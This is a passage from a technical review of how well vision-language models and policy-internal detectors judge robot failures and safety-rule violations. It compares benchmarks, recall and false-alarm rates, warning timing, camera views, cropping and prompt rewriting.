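The single-frame labels provide a baseline for these scores. For a mixed pair, with one failure and one non-failure, a user could have the model label each picture separately, prefer the one labelled safe, and guess when the labels agree. With ER 1.6's recalls, this method would be right on 75.8% of mixed pairs. If the user guessed on all other pairs, it would be right on 62.9% overall, better than the 57.8% that ER 1.6 got by comparing the pictures directly. The same calculation gives 61.0% for GPT-5.5, which did better than that when it saw both pictures together.

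Even a reliable ranking wouldn't give the filter a boundary between safe and failed states, because one state can be safer than another when both are acceptable, both are failures, or only the safer one is acceptable.

### Watching a short clip

A clip should make the task easier, because a moving carton is evidence of contact even when the point of contact is hidden. Tabbara and colleagues cut 276 clips, each about a second long and made up of ten consecutive frames, and asked whether any frame contained a violation.

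| Model | Failure recall, one frame | Failure recall, clip | Safe recall, one frame | Safe recall, clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 0.564 | 0.376 | 0.952 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.528 | 0.360 | 0.912 | 0.931 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.552 | 0.180 | 0.776 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.332 | 0.069 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 0.856 | 0.058 | 0.356 | 0.954 |

Failure recall fell for nine of the eleven models and rose only for Cosmos v3 Super, from 0 to 0.079. Plain accuracy isn't useful here because most of the clips were failures. Three models called every clip safe and scored 0.315, which implies that about 189 of the 276 clips were failures. Always answering "violation" would have scored 0.685, while the most accurate model, ER 1.6, scored 0.547.

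The result doesn't prove that temporal context is harmful, because the two tests differed in more than the number of frames. The clips and the single frames are different samples, and a clip counts as a failure even if the arm brushes the carton in only one of its ten frames. The answer format also changed, from words to +1 or −1. RoboBrain2.0-32B went from flagging most samples to flagging almost none, which looks more like an effect of the format than a change in what it could detect. A cleaner test would have the models judge the same final moment with and without the nine earlier frames.

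A one-second clip of ten frames may also miss the relevant moment. If the arm pushed the carton five seconds earlier, the clip shows the carton's initial position no better than a single picture does. A picture from before the robot started would show it, but none of Tabbara and colleagues' tests included one. A clip label, like an outcome verdict, also doesn't identify the frame in which the violation happened.

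### When failures are rare

The test set was half failures. Failures should be much rarer on a working robot, so a larger share of the alarms will be false.

Suppose that a robot records 10,000 frames, of which 100 are failures. At ER 1.6's rates, the judge catches about 56 of the failures and misses about 44. It also raises a false alarm on 4.8% of the 9,900 harmless frames, which is about 475 frames. Of the 531 or so alarms, about one in ten is real. This share is the judge's precision. If p is the share of frames that are failures, r the failure recall and s the safe recall, then

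precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

| Share of frames that are failures | Precision at ER 1.6's rates | Precision at GPT-5.5's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 86% |
| 10% | 57% | 40% |
| 1% | 11% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.6% |

The estimate of 475 false alarms is rough because it is based on 12 false alarms in 250 frames. With sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, or roughly 270 to 810 false alarms. The harmless frames in the test also came from scenes designed to be risky. Many ordinary frames show an arm nowhere near the bottle, and a judge may get those right more often.

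If 1% of frames are failures, a judge with ER 1.6's failure recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.57% for half of its alarms to be real. A test with 250 harmless frames is too small to establish this, because a judge that raised no false alarms in it could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.57% would take more than 500 independent harmless frames with no false alarms.

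### Why more frames don't mean more chances

A failure recall of 0.564 per frame would be enough to catch almost every failure if the judge's errors were independent from frame to frame, because a failure usually lasts for many frames and the judge has to notice it only once. Suppose the 100 failure frames in the example belong to ten failures of ten frames each. With independent errors, the probability of missing all ten frames of one failure would be 0.436 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 4,000, so the judge would almost certainly catch all ten failures.

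But consecutive frames look nearly the same. If the judge misses a contact because the gripper hides it, the gripper will probably still hide it a twentieth of a second later. At the other extreme, the judge might recognise five or six of the ten failures in every frame and miss the other four or five completely. Its recall per frame would still be about 0.56. Tabbara and colleagues report only the average over sampled frames, which fits either case.

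False alarms can persist in the same way. A common remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row before reacting. If errors were independent, this would cut ER 1.6's false-alarm rate from 4.8% to 0.23%, but it would also reduce the chance of detecting a failure in any given pair of frames to 32%. If the judge flags an odd-looking shadow in every frame where it appears, waiting for a second alarm removes very few false alarms.

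Some evidence suggests that extra frames add little. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a detector for household hazards in which a small VLM watches the video and passes doubtful cases to a larger one. They varied how many frames per second the detector examined after the first sign of risk. The share of videos in which the detector's alarm came at the best time rose from 13.7% at one frame per second to only 16.2% at ten. At ten frames per second, the detector had more false triggers and a slightly lower overall score than at five.

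A tester should therefore run the judge on whole recordings and count failures as events. The useful numbers are how many failures the judge missed entirely and how many separate false alarms it raised per hour.

### Recognising hazards without a specific rule

Tabbara and colleagues' rule specifies the object to avoid. Other researchers test what roboticists call semantic safety, which is whether a model can recognise a hazard from common sense, for example that a child shouldn't be handed a hot drink. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, an early benchmark for this. The paper's best result was 84.3% agreement with the benchmark's answers, using rules of conduct that a program had generated.

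*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to images and video. The researchers turned some hospital injury reports into written scenarios and others into short AI-generated videos, and asked people for the correct answers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. All the model families did worse on video, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1.

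The gap suggests that the models miss some dangers in video that they would identify from a written description, but it doesn't measure vision alone because the scenarios differ between the two formats. A written scenario already includes the facts that matter, such as a pill in a toddler's mouth, while a model judging a video has to find the pill first.

In another part of the benchmark, the model receives a physical limit, such as a maximum weight of 20 kg, and must point to the objects in a picture that the robot may handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics version of Gemini on 200 examples with written reasoning, and it broke the limits less often than any of the major models they tested. A developer with a fixed set of rules may be able to improve a judge considerably with a few hundred labelled pictures,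 though this experiment covered only static images.

HomeSafe-Bench comes closer to monitoring a robot at work. It contains 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots causing a hazard. The VLM examines each video in overlapping two-second windows and answers "safe" or gives the time when the hazard appears. Annotators marked when the robot first visibly headed for danger and when the harm occurred. An alarm before the first mark is effectively a false alarm.

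| Model | Alarm before any visible danger | No alarm before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 9.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7% | 55.5% |

Most of these models raise alarms too readily, the opposite of what Tabbara and colleagues found. Qwen3-VL-8B never reported a failure in their 500 frames, but in nearly half of the HomeSafe-Bench videos it raised an alarm before there was anything to report. A model's bias in one test is therefore a poor guide to its bias in another. In HomeSafe-Bench, the model has several windows per video in which to raise an alarm and is asked about any hazard, while Tabbara and colleagues asked about one named object.

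Every video in HomeSafe-Bench contains a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model correctly labels a hazard-free recording as safe. Jindal and colleagues' video set is better suited to this because it has 193 videos that show no realistic injury, alongside 94 that do.

Real footage of accidents is scarce, which limits all such tests. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, generated 1,207 images of laboratory scenes because staging real hazards would be dangerous. Generated images can test whether a model recognises an open flame near a solvent, but they are a weaker test of whether a gripper is touching a bottle, because there is no simulator log to check the answer against. *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark for indoor hazards that includes images, video and panoramas, reports that training on its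 data substantially improves hazard recognition. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that yes-or-no judgments are too narrow, because a robot in trouble also has to choose between recovering by itself and handing control to a person.

Google DeepMind has since replaced the best model in the eleven-model test. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new model assigns video frames to one of five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy, where random guessing would give 20%. When locating a critical event in time, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it is off by 0.96 seconds on average, or about 19 control steps at 20 steps per second. They also report gains in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. None of these results measures failure recall for a rule about a named object, so they don't show whether ER 2 would beat 0.564. The model card,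 Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

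## Warning before the failure happens

A correct state label can still come too late, because it indicates contact only once the robot is touching the bottle. To prevent a failure, a judge has to warn while the robot can still stop or turn away. Farooq and colleagues tested whether VLMs can do this for mobile robots.

### Three small models and 25 recordings

The recordings contain 34,912 frames from three datasets. HuRoN shows a robot driving indoors among pedestrians, CrowdBot shows one moving through crowds outdoors, and the third dataset contains indoor recordings of the TIAGo robot, supplied by its manufacturer, PAL Robotics. The labels depend mainly on measured distances to people or obstacles, and the thresholds differ between datasets.

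| Dataset | Frames | "Unsafe" | "Potentially unsafe" | Share of frames unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRoN | 16,862 | Contact, or a pedestrian within 0.6 m | 0.6 to 1.2 m, or a proximity signal | 1.3% |
| PAL | 9,249 | Obstacle within 0.35 m | 0.35 to 0.80 m | 10.4% |
| CrowdBot | 8,801 | Person or obstacle within 0.5 m | 0.5 to 1.2 m | 2.8% |

Overall, 71.6% of the frames are safe, 24.3% are potentially unsafe and 4.1% are unsafe.

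The three judges, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, are open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they are far from the strongest VLMs of 2026. Each model judged every frame from a short history ending with that frame. The researchers tested histories of 2 to 32 frames in steps of two, running each length once with images alone and once with added readings from odometry (the robot's record of its own movement) and LiDAR (laser distance measurements). They did not fine-tune the models, and they left the distance thresholds out of the prompt because these would have given away the labelling rule.

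Qwen had the highest accuracy at every history length, between 71.7% and 73.4% from pictures alone. A program that always answered "safe" would score 71.6%. With 32 pictures, Qwen recognised 91.7% of the safe frames, 30.9% of the potentially unsafe frames and none of the unsafe ones. When it was also given sensor readings, it recognised 50.4% of the potentially unsafe frames, but its overall accuracy fell slightly, to 72.8%. No model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419, in any of the 96 configurations.

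Farooq and colleagues suggest that camera motion, blur and hidden objects may make the moment of near-contact hard to recognise, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the PAL recordings, the labels come from a laser scanner, and half of the configurations included obstacle distances from LiDAR, which camera blur doesn't affect. The thresholds missing from the prompt may matter more. Someone who didn't know them might not describe a pedestrian 55 cm away as "extreme proximity".

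The low recall also depends on how the test counts answers. It counts "potentially unsafe" as wrong for an unsafe frame, although a robot that slowed down for either answer would react the same way. For Qwen with sensor readings and 32 frames, the published scores imply that the model answered "potentially unsafe" about 8,610 times and was wrong about 4,325 times. At most 3,890 of those wrong answers can have been on safe frames, so at least 430 were on unsafe frames. This means the model answered "potentially unsafe" for at least 30% of the unsafe frames.

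Longer histories didn't reliably improve accuracy. Qwen's accuracy with sensor readings rose from 68.6% with 2 frames to 72.8% with 32, but InternVL's accuracy from pictures alone fell from 66.1% to 54.2%. LLaVA's accuracy changed little beyond 4 frames. The tests stopped at 32 frames because longer histories could exhaust the available memory.

### When a warning comes in time

For the timing test, Farooq and colleagues measure how long before the unsafe event the answer "potentially unsafe" comes:

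lead time = start of the unsafe event − time of the warning

They compare this with the time that the robot needs in order to stop:

required time = reaction time + braking time + safety margin

braking time = speed / deceleration

A robot driving at 1 m/s that can brake at 0.5 m/s² takes 1/0.5 = 2 seconds to stop. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a margin of 0.5 seconds, it needs 3 seconds of warning.

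The researchers accept warnings up to a fixed interval before the required time, and they repeat the analysis with intervals from 1 to 5 seconds. With an interval of 2 seconds, the robot in the example needs its warning 3 to 5 seconds before the event.

| Time of the warning | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds before | Too early |
| 4 seconds before | Actionable |
| 2 seconds before | Too late |
| At or after the start of the event, or never | Missed |

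A judge can do perfectly on the classification test and still fail this one, because the potentially unsafe label depends on the current distance, while the right time to warn also depends on speed. Suppose a judge reproduces the HuRoN distance thresholds perfectly, so it first warns at 1.2 m. If the robot in the example drives straight at a standing pedestrian, it reaches the unsafe distance of 0.6 m only 0.6 seconds later, so the warning is too late. If the robot instead follows a pedestrian at 1 m for 20 seconds before closing in, the judge's warnings match the labels throughout, but the first one is too early.

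### The results on 86 unsafe events

The researchers chose 24 configurations of Qwen and InternVL based on the classification results, before looking at warning times. The table shows results for five of these at the widest accepted interval, 5 seconds. Coverage is the share of events with any warning beforehand, whether or not it was well timed.

| Configuration | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed | Coverage |
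|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, pictures, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 | 91.9% |
| InternVL, pictures, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 | 97.7% |
| InternVL, pictures and sensors, 30 frames | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 | 97.7% |
| Qwen, pictures and sensors, 6 frames | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 | 90.7% |
| Qwen, pictures and sensors, 32 frames | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 | 76.7% |

The best configuration gave an actionable warning for 19 of the 86 events, or 22.1%. With a 1-second interval, it did so for only nine. Sampling error alone could move the 22.1% by about nine points either way, so the test can't rank the top configurations. Too-early warnings were the most common outcome for both models.

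Farooq and colleagues conclude that a VLM may detect a developing danger before the unsafe moment, even if it misses the moment itself. They therefore recommend using "potentially unsafe" as the warning signal. The high coverage is consistent with their conclusion, but a monitor that warned all the time would also cover every event, and most of its warnings would probably count as too early.

The warning results don't include a false-alarm rate, but the classification results allow an estimate. Qwen with sensor readings and 32 frames raised some kind of alarm on about 15.5% of the safe frames. InternVL with 6 pictures had an accuracy of 54.3%, which means it raised an alarm on between 24% and 58% of the safe frames. The lower figure assumes that all its correct answers were on safe frames. InternVL missed only 2 events, compared with 20 for Qwen, but it raised false alarms more often.

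False alarms at these rates make high coverage easy to reach. A monitor that flagged 15.5% of frames at random would have a 97% chance of giving at least one warning in any 20 frames. Some false alarms are probably harmless borderline cases, such as a warning about a pedestrian 1.3 m away. But the timing formula uses only one warning time per event. If that is the time of the first warning, a monitor that started warning 10 seconds before the event and continued would count as too early, even though it was also warning at the right moment.

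A better test would compare the seconds before a collision with moments when a person was equally close but no collision followed. If the judge gave warnings at about the same rate in both cases, it would be responding to closeness, not to the approaching collision.

### Stronger models and near misses

Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, include such near misses in a simulated test. In a near miss, the robot and the person are within 1.5 m of each other but no collision follows. The robot shares a home with the person, and the VLM sees three moments from a short clip and must say whether the robot is about to hit the person, something else, or nothing. The test has 150 clips for each answer.

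The table shows results for ordinary colour pictures from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head. Macro-F1 is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the three answers. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 42.3% | 34.0% |
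| Human expert, on some of the clips | 59.9% | 46.9% |

These three are much stronger general models than those Farooq and colleagues tested, but they still raise many false alarms. The best macro-F1 for any combination of model and picture type was 51.2%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 raised the fewest false alarms on near misses but was the worst of the three at predicting collisions with the person. The expert's result suggests that the pictures are part of the difficulty, though the expert did better overall than any of the models.

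The models did worst when the robot was about to hit furniture or a wall. In about half of their errors on these clips, they warned about the person instead. A robot that stopped at any alarm would still avoid the collision, but one that steered away from the person might not.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot among pedestrians. The model raised an alarm on 10 of 12 near misses. Its answers nearly always agreed with its own estimates of distance and movement, but those estimates correlated only weakly with the measured values. This suggests a problem with perception rather than with the final decision.

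These tests cover collisions that are about to happen. In the simulated clips, collisions with the person occur 0.17 to 0.67 seconds after the last picture, and collisions with the surroundings occur within about a second. The robot in the braking example needs 3 seconds, so even a perfect score on this benchmark wouldn't show that a judge could warn it in time.

HomeSafe-Bench defines good timing in a way that suits a safety filter better. Pu and colleagues had annotators mark the point of no return in each video, after which the robot can no longer prevent the harm. This is roughly when a safety filter's safety value V falls below zero. The best window for an alarm starts when the robot first visibly heads for danger and ends 200 milliseconds before the point of no return. InternVL3.5-8B raised alarms in this window most often, in 22.2% of the videos, compared with 14.8% for Claude Opus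 4.1 and 13.9% for GPT-5.1.

For robot arms, there is less direct evidence about VLM warnings. *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) combines a VLA with a supervisor that predicts failures and corrects the robot's actions. Farooq and colleagues describe this supervisor as a VLM. They also cite work by Peña-Narvaez and colleagues in which a vision-language monitor estimates near-future risks and switches the robot to a fallback action. A higher success rate for such a system would show that the supervision helps, but not how many of the warnings were right, because a false alarm can lead to a harmless correction that doesn't affect the success rate.

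### Reading the policy instead of asking a VLM

A detector can also look for signs of failure inside the policy that controls the robot. As a VLA turns pictures into actions, it computes many internal numbers, which researchers call features or activations. A small program can learn which patterns in these numbers are associated with failure.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains such a detector on successful and failed attempts. The detector computes a single score for the likelihood of failure and can also work on tasks outside its training data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in SAFE's training, which labels every step of a failed attempt as "failure", including the steps before anything went wrong. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the correct grasp also counts as a failure.

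Their own detector, Hide-and-Seek, also needs only the final outcome of each attempt. It learns to give the most suspicious step of a failed attempt a higher score than the most suspicious step of a successful one. Within each failed attempt, it finds the sharpest rise in the score and learns to keep later scores above earlier ones.

Other detectors need no data from failed attempts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which warns of failure when the camera observations are unfamiliar for several steps in a row and the policy is also uncertain what to do, so that repeated sampling gives widely different actions. It requires both signs because an unfamiliar picture alone may be harmless, for example if someone has changed the tablecloth.

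*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the policy's features are far from those in its training data and whether its successive plans agree. Many policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. They conflict if, for the same moment, one plan moves the gripper left towards the cup and the next moves it right. A single change of plan can be normal, so the detector smooths its measure of disagreement over time. It raises an alarm if the features are too far from the training data or the plans disagree too much.

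*Foresight* (2026) uses a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a given action. Its failure detector takes the world model's internal features as input and, like Hide-and-Seek, learns only from final outcomes.

| Detector | What it measures | Needs failed attempts for training | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Features of the policy | Yes | Failures unlike those in its training data |
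| FIPER | Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions | No | Confident mistakes in familiar scenes |
| VLA-FAIL | Unfamiliar features or conflicting plans | No | Confident stopping, or ignoring the instruction |
| Foresight | Features of a world model | Yes | Harm during attempts that count as successes |

Park and colleagues compared several detectors on tasks that were not in the detectors' training data. OpenVLA and π0 are VLAs like π0.5, and VLABench is another set of simulated tasks. The figures are balanced accuracies for whole attempts.

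| Detector | OpenVLA on LIBERO | π0 on LIBERO | π0.5 on VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.834 | 0.892 | 0.713 |
| SAFE (better version) | 0.775 | 0.801 | 0.641 |
| FIPER's action-uncertainty score alone | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.591 |

The last row covers only half of FIPER, and the other two detectors had the advantage of learning from failures. Park and colleagues also tested a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the OpenVLA attempts. They asked it at each step whether the robot had failed, and counted the attempt as a failure if any answer was yes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.712, compared with 0.843 for Hide-and-Seek on familiar and unfamiliar tasks together. The VLM was not trained on these attempts, while Hide-and-Seek learned from attempts by the same policy.

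### How early these detectors warn

An alarm early in an attempt can still come after the failure. Seligmann and colleagues measure how far through a failed attempt the first alarm comes, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and count a missed failure as 1. A detector that always fires at the start would get a perfect time, so they combine the times at a range of precision levels into one score. VLA-FAIL's scores on six real tasks with two policies ranged from 0.08 to 0.49, where lower is better.

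These scores measure how much time an alarm saves compared with waiting for the attempt to run out. They don't show whether the block had already fallen when the alarm sounded, because the researchers didn't mark a moment of failure, which they considered arbitrary when a policy can try again. Scores also aren't directly comparable across tasks, because an alarm at the very start is usually right if a policy fails nearly every time.

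Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a VLM, to find the moment of failure in the videos. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came close to that moment, much earlier than the end of the attempt, but this may not leave enough time to prevent the failure. The comparison also depends on the VLM's judgment of when the failure happened, although the researchers checked how well it agreed with people.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for signals in the steps before a failure. They blocked part of the camera's view, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%, and trained a simple classifier on its activations. In failed attempts, the classifier ranked a step shortly before failure above another step 97.2% of the time, but because such steps are rare, its average precision was only 0.352. When they shook the camera instead, the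 ranking score fell to 68.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Both scores come from failed attempts only, so they don't show how often the classifier would raise a false alarm during successful attempts.

### Task failure and broken rules

Detectors that learn from outcomes, such as SAFE, Foresight and Hide-and-Seek, predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will break a safety rule. Tabbara and colleagues recorded many attempts that completed the task despite breaking a rule, and these detectors would learn to treat such violations as normal.

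FIPER and VLA-FAIL don't learn from outcome labels, but they have a similar weakness. If a policy has never learned to avoid the bottle, they can miss the collision because the policy's features still look familiar and its plans still agree. The user also can't add a new rule to any of these detectors just by stating it, but can state it in a VLM's prompt.

A developer could retrain an outcome-based detector with labels for broken rules, but this would require examples of each rule being broken. Seligmann and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a VLM to catch failures that depend on the meaning of the instruction. An earlier system, Sentinel, already pairs a check on the policy's plans with questions to a VLM. For the bottle, the VLM would still have to recognise the danger before contact, and the policy's own signals might not show that a check was needed.

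## Choosing the camera view and the wording of the question

A VLM's verdict depends on the pictures and the prompt as well as on what the robot did. In one FailBench recording, a robot arm putting food in a box reached for some black grapes, but its gripper never closed. The grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemma all three views, and it output "success", with a reasoning trace that placed the grapes inside the gripper.

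### What one camera hides and another shows

One camera may not show whether an object is in the gripper or behind it, and the arm can hide the object completely (occlusion), much like the hidden contacts in Tabbara and colleagues' scenes. A second camera at a different angle often shows where the object is, but the model has to compare the views and identify the misleading one, and Gemma accepted the view that suggested success.

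Extra views can help a lot. Pacaud and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model several times on simulated failures, changing only the pictures. The model judged 63% of attempts correctly with start and end pictures from one camera, and 81% with pictures from four cameras. Accuracy was only 72% when the researchers merged all the four-camera pictures into a single image, as some earlier detectors do. Merging leaves fewer pixels for each view. This model was trained on four-camera examples, so a general-purpose VLM may gain less from the same cameras. On FailBench's contact-rich assembly attempts, judges perform close to chance even with three views of each attempt, including one from the wrist.

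*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared merged and separate pictures for general-purpose models, using simple grid-world games instead of robot video. GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successful attempts with merged pictures and 78% with separate ones. Across ten models, the share of matched pairs in which the judge accepted the success and rejected the failure rose from 16% with merged pictures to 34% with separate ones. No model did worse with separate pictures. But the difference is not statistically significant, and the prompts also differed between the two formats. The GPT-4o percentages appear to be based on only about 18 attempts.

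### Cropping to the part that decides the outcome

When the deciding evidence covers a few dozen pixels, most of the picture distracts the judge. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore added a step before the judgment. A VLM acting as a localizer receives four frames and the task instruction, but not the outcome, and draws one rectangle around the region that should show whether the attempt worked. The program crops images from fixed cameras to that rectangle and leaves images from moving cameras, such as wrist cameras, uncropped. The judge then receives these images with the usual question and prompt.

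With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The table shows the largest changes and also includes contact-rich assembly.

| Source | Attempts | Full picture | Crop | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulated) | 300 | 0.693 | 0.800 | 58 | 26 |
| RoboArena | 100 | 0.740 | 0.810 | 12 | 5 |
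| RoboMeter | 120 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 11 | 5 |
| RH20T | 300 | 0.655 | 0.701 | 41 | 27 |
| Contact-rich assembly | 124 | 0.567 | 0.591 | 12 | 9 |
| RoboMeter (simulated) | 300 | 0.857 | 0.837 | 25 | 31 |
| Altered household recordings | 100 | 0.780 | 0.740 | 5 | 9 |
| PhAIL (moving items between bins) | 80 | 0.918 | 0.873 | 3 | 9 |

The other five sources with both outcomes gained between 1.7 and 2.9 points. On the source that contains only failures, failure recall fell from 0.567 to 0.500.

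The overall improvement from cropping is unlikely to be due to chance, but about half of it comes from SimplerEnv. Across the other twelve sources, cropping corrected 165 verdicts and made 134 correct ones wrong, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. Some of the losses are just as uncertain. PhAIL has only 13 successes, so one more misjudged success would lower its balanced accuracy by almost four points.

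Cropping may have made the judge less accurate on the altered household recordings for a different reason. In half of the failures in those recordings, the robot handled the wrong object, and a crop around one object can remove the other object that the judge needs for comparison.

This matters even more for safety rules. The localizer works from the task instruction, so in the cup scene it would probably draw its rectangle around the cup and tray, and a wine bottle lying at the other end of the table would be cropped out. Anyone who crops pictures for a safety judge should also give the localizer the rule and check that every named object stays in view.

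Navasardyan and colleagues also tried other combinations of localizer and judge. Gemma scored 0.768 on full pictures, 0.775 with its own rectangles and 0.787 with Gemini's. On SimplerEnv, Gemini's rectangles added 10.7 points to Gemini's own score but nothing to Gemma's. Poor rectangles can lower a judge's score substantially. On the source that includes the grapes, Gemma's own rectangles cut its score from 0.842 to 0.727, while Gemini's raised it to 0.849.

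Blacking out everything outside Gemini's rectangle gave Gemma 0.784, nearly as good as cropping. Enlarging the crop to the original picture size gave 0.774. Cropping therefore seems to help mainly by removing distractions. It can't add detail that the camera didn't record, so a closer camera might help where a crop does not.

### Rewriting the prompt from demonstrations

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) presents Demo2Reward, a method that uses a few successful demonstrations to improve a judge's prompt. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives five frames from an attempt and answers 1 if the task is complete in the last frame and 0 otherwise. Its answers serve as rewards for training a policy.

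In one simulated task, the robot has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The original prompt described the task in those general terms and told the judge to evaluate the robot's behaviour. With this prompt, the judge reported success in 5.3% of the clips where the task was unfinished, but in only 0.6% of those where it was finished. When the researchers trained a policy on these verdicts, its rewards rose but it never completed the task.

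Demo2Reward first cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the first frame, each one step longer than the one before. A demonstration of 100 steps gives 100 clips, each labeled with whether the task is complete by its last frame. Three demonstrations were enough for the simulated tasks.

A second VLM then rewrites the prompt. It receives the current prompt, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. The judge tries the new prompt on all the clips, and the program keeps it only if it improves this score:

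score = share of unfinished clips judged unfinished + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged finished

The program repeats this 100 times. It also runs the whole search ten times, with different starting points and two sizes of rewriting model, and keeps the best prompt.

The restarts are necessary because the score strongly favours caution. A prompt that makes the judge answer "unfinished" every time scores 1.00, the same as one that makes it accept every finished clip and 1% of the unfinished ones. A search that finds the first kind of prompt rarely moves on to another kind.

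The following table shows the results for four tasks. The balanced accuracies follow from the published error rates.

| Task | False successes, before and after | True successes recognised, before and after | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% | 0.48, 0.57 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% | 0.50, 0.71 |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% | 0.87, 0.84 |
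| Put a square nut on a square peg | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% | 0.66, 0.53 |

The new prompts removed all the false successes, but balanced accuracy fell in two of the four tasks. These results come from the same clips the program used to choose the prompts, so they probably overstate how well the prompts work on new recordings. Every clip also comes from a successful demonstration, so an "unfinished" clip shows a robot on its way to success rather than one that has dropped the nut.

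The policies' performance is a more independent test of the prompts. In simulation, the new prompts raised the policies' success rates by up to 40%. After about 100 attempts on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy's success rate was 20% higher than with the original prompt. It did about as well as a policy trained with a hand-written test of success.

This can work even if the judge misses most successes, because a missed success only withholds a reward, whereas a false success rewards the wrong behaviour. The same judge would be impractical as a monitor, since with the new nut prompt it would report failure after 85% of successful attempts.

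The rewritten prompts describe visible evidence. The one for the nut task requires a grey ring to sit fully on a red cylinder with no visible gap, and tells the judge to ignore intermediate actions. Among the stranger prompts, one calls a blue stick red and another relies on a green dot near the spout of a coffee machine. For the task of closing a box with its cover, one version requires the cover to be on the box, while another requires the box to be visibly off the table. Policies trained with the different versions reached similar success rates.

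Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that the odd descriptions match how the VLM perceives the scene. They also warn that the method could overfit if visual conditions change after the demonstrations, so such a prompt may stop working when the scene changes. A person should therefore read the final prompt, remove any condition unrelated to the task, and test the prompt again, because the removed condition may have been what made it work.

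Demonstrations can also provide reference pictures of success. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small set of images of a simulated robot closing a tap. The judge's accuracy was 42% with the current picture alone and 100% with reference pictures added. But when the arm was in a position unlike those in the demonstrations, the judge recognised only 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Nothing blocked the view in these pictures, so the unusual arm position alone seems to have caused the errors.

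Liu and colleagues have the judge assess the frame most similar to a successful one instead of the last frame, which avoids many awkward poses and hidden objects. But if the robot puts the cup on the tray and then knocks it off, the selected frame may show the cup still on the tray. Giving the judge more reference material doesn't always help. In Gumbsch and colleagues' tests, adding a demonstration video to the judge's input led to worse policies.

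### The same instruction in other words

A user might write "put the cup on the tray" or "the cup should end up on the tray" for the same task. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured how such differences affect a judge's scores, using 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of the instructions. Three language models checked that each rewording kept the original meaning. The judge scored each recording's progress from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 1 and 2 as failure and 4 and 5 as success.

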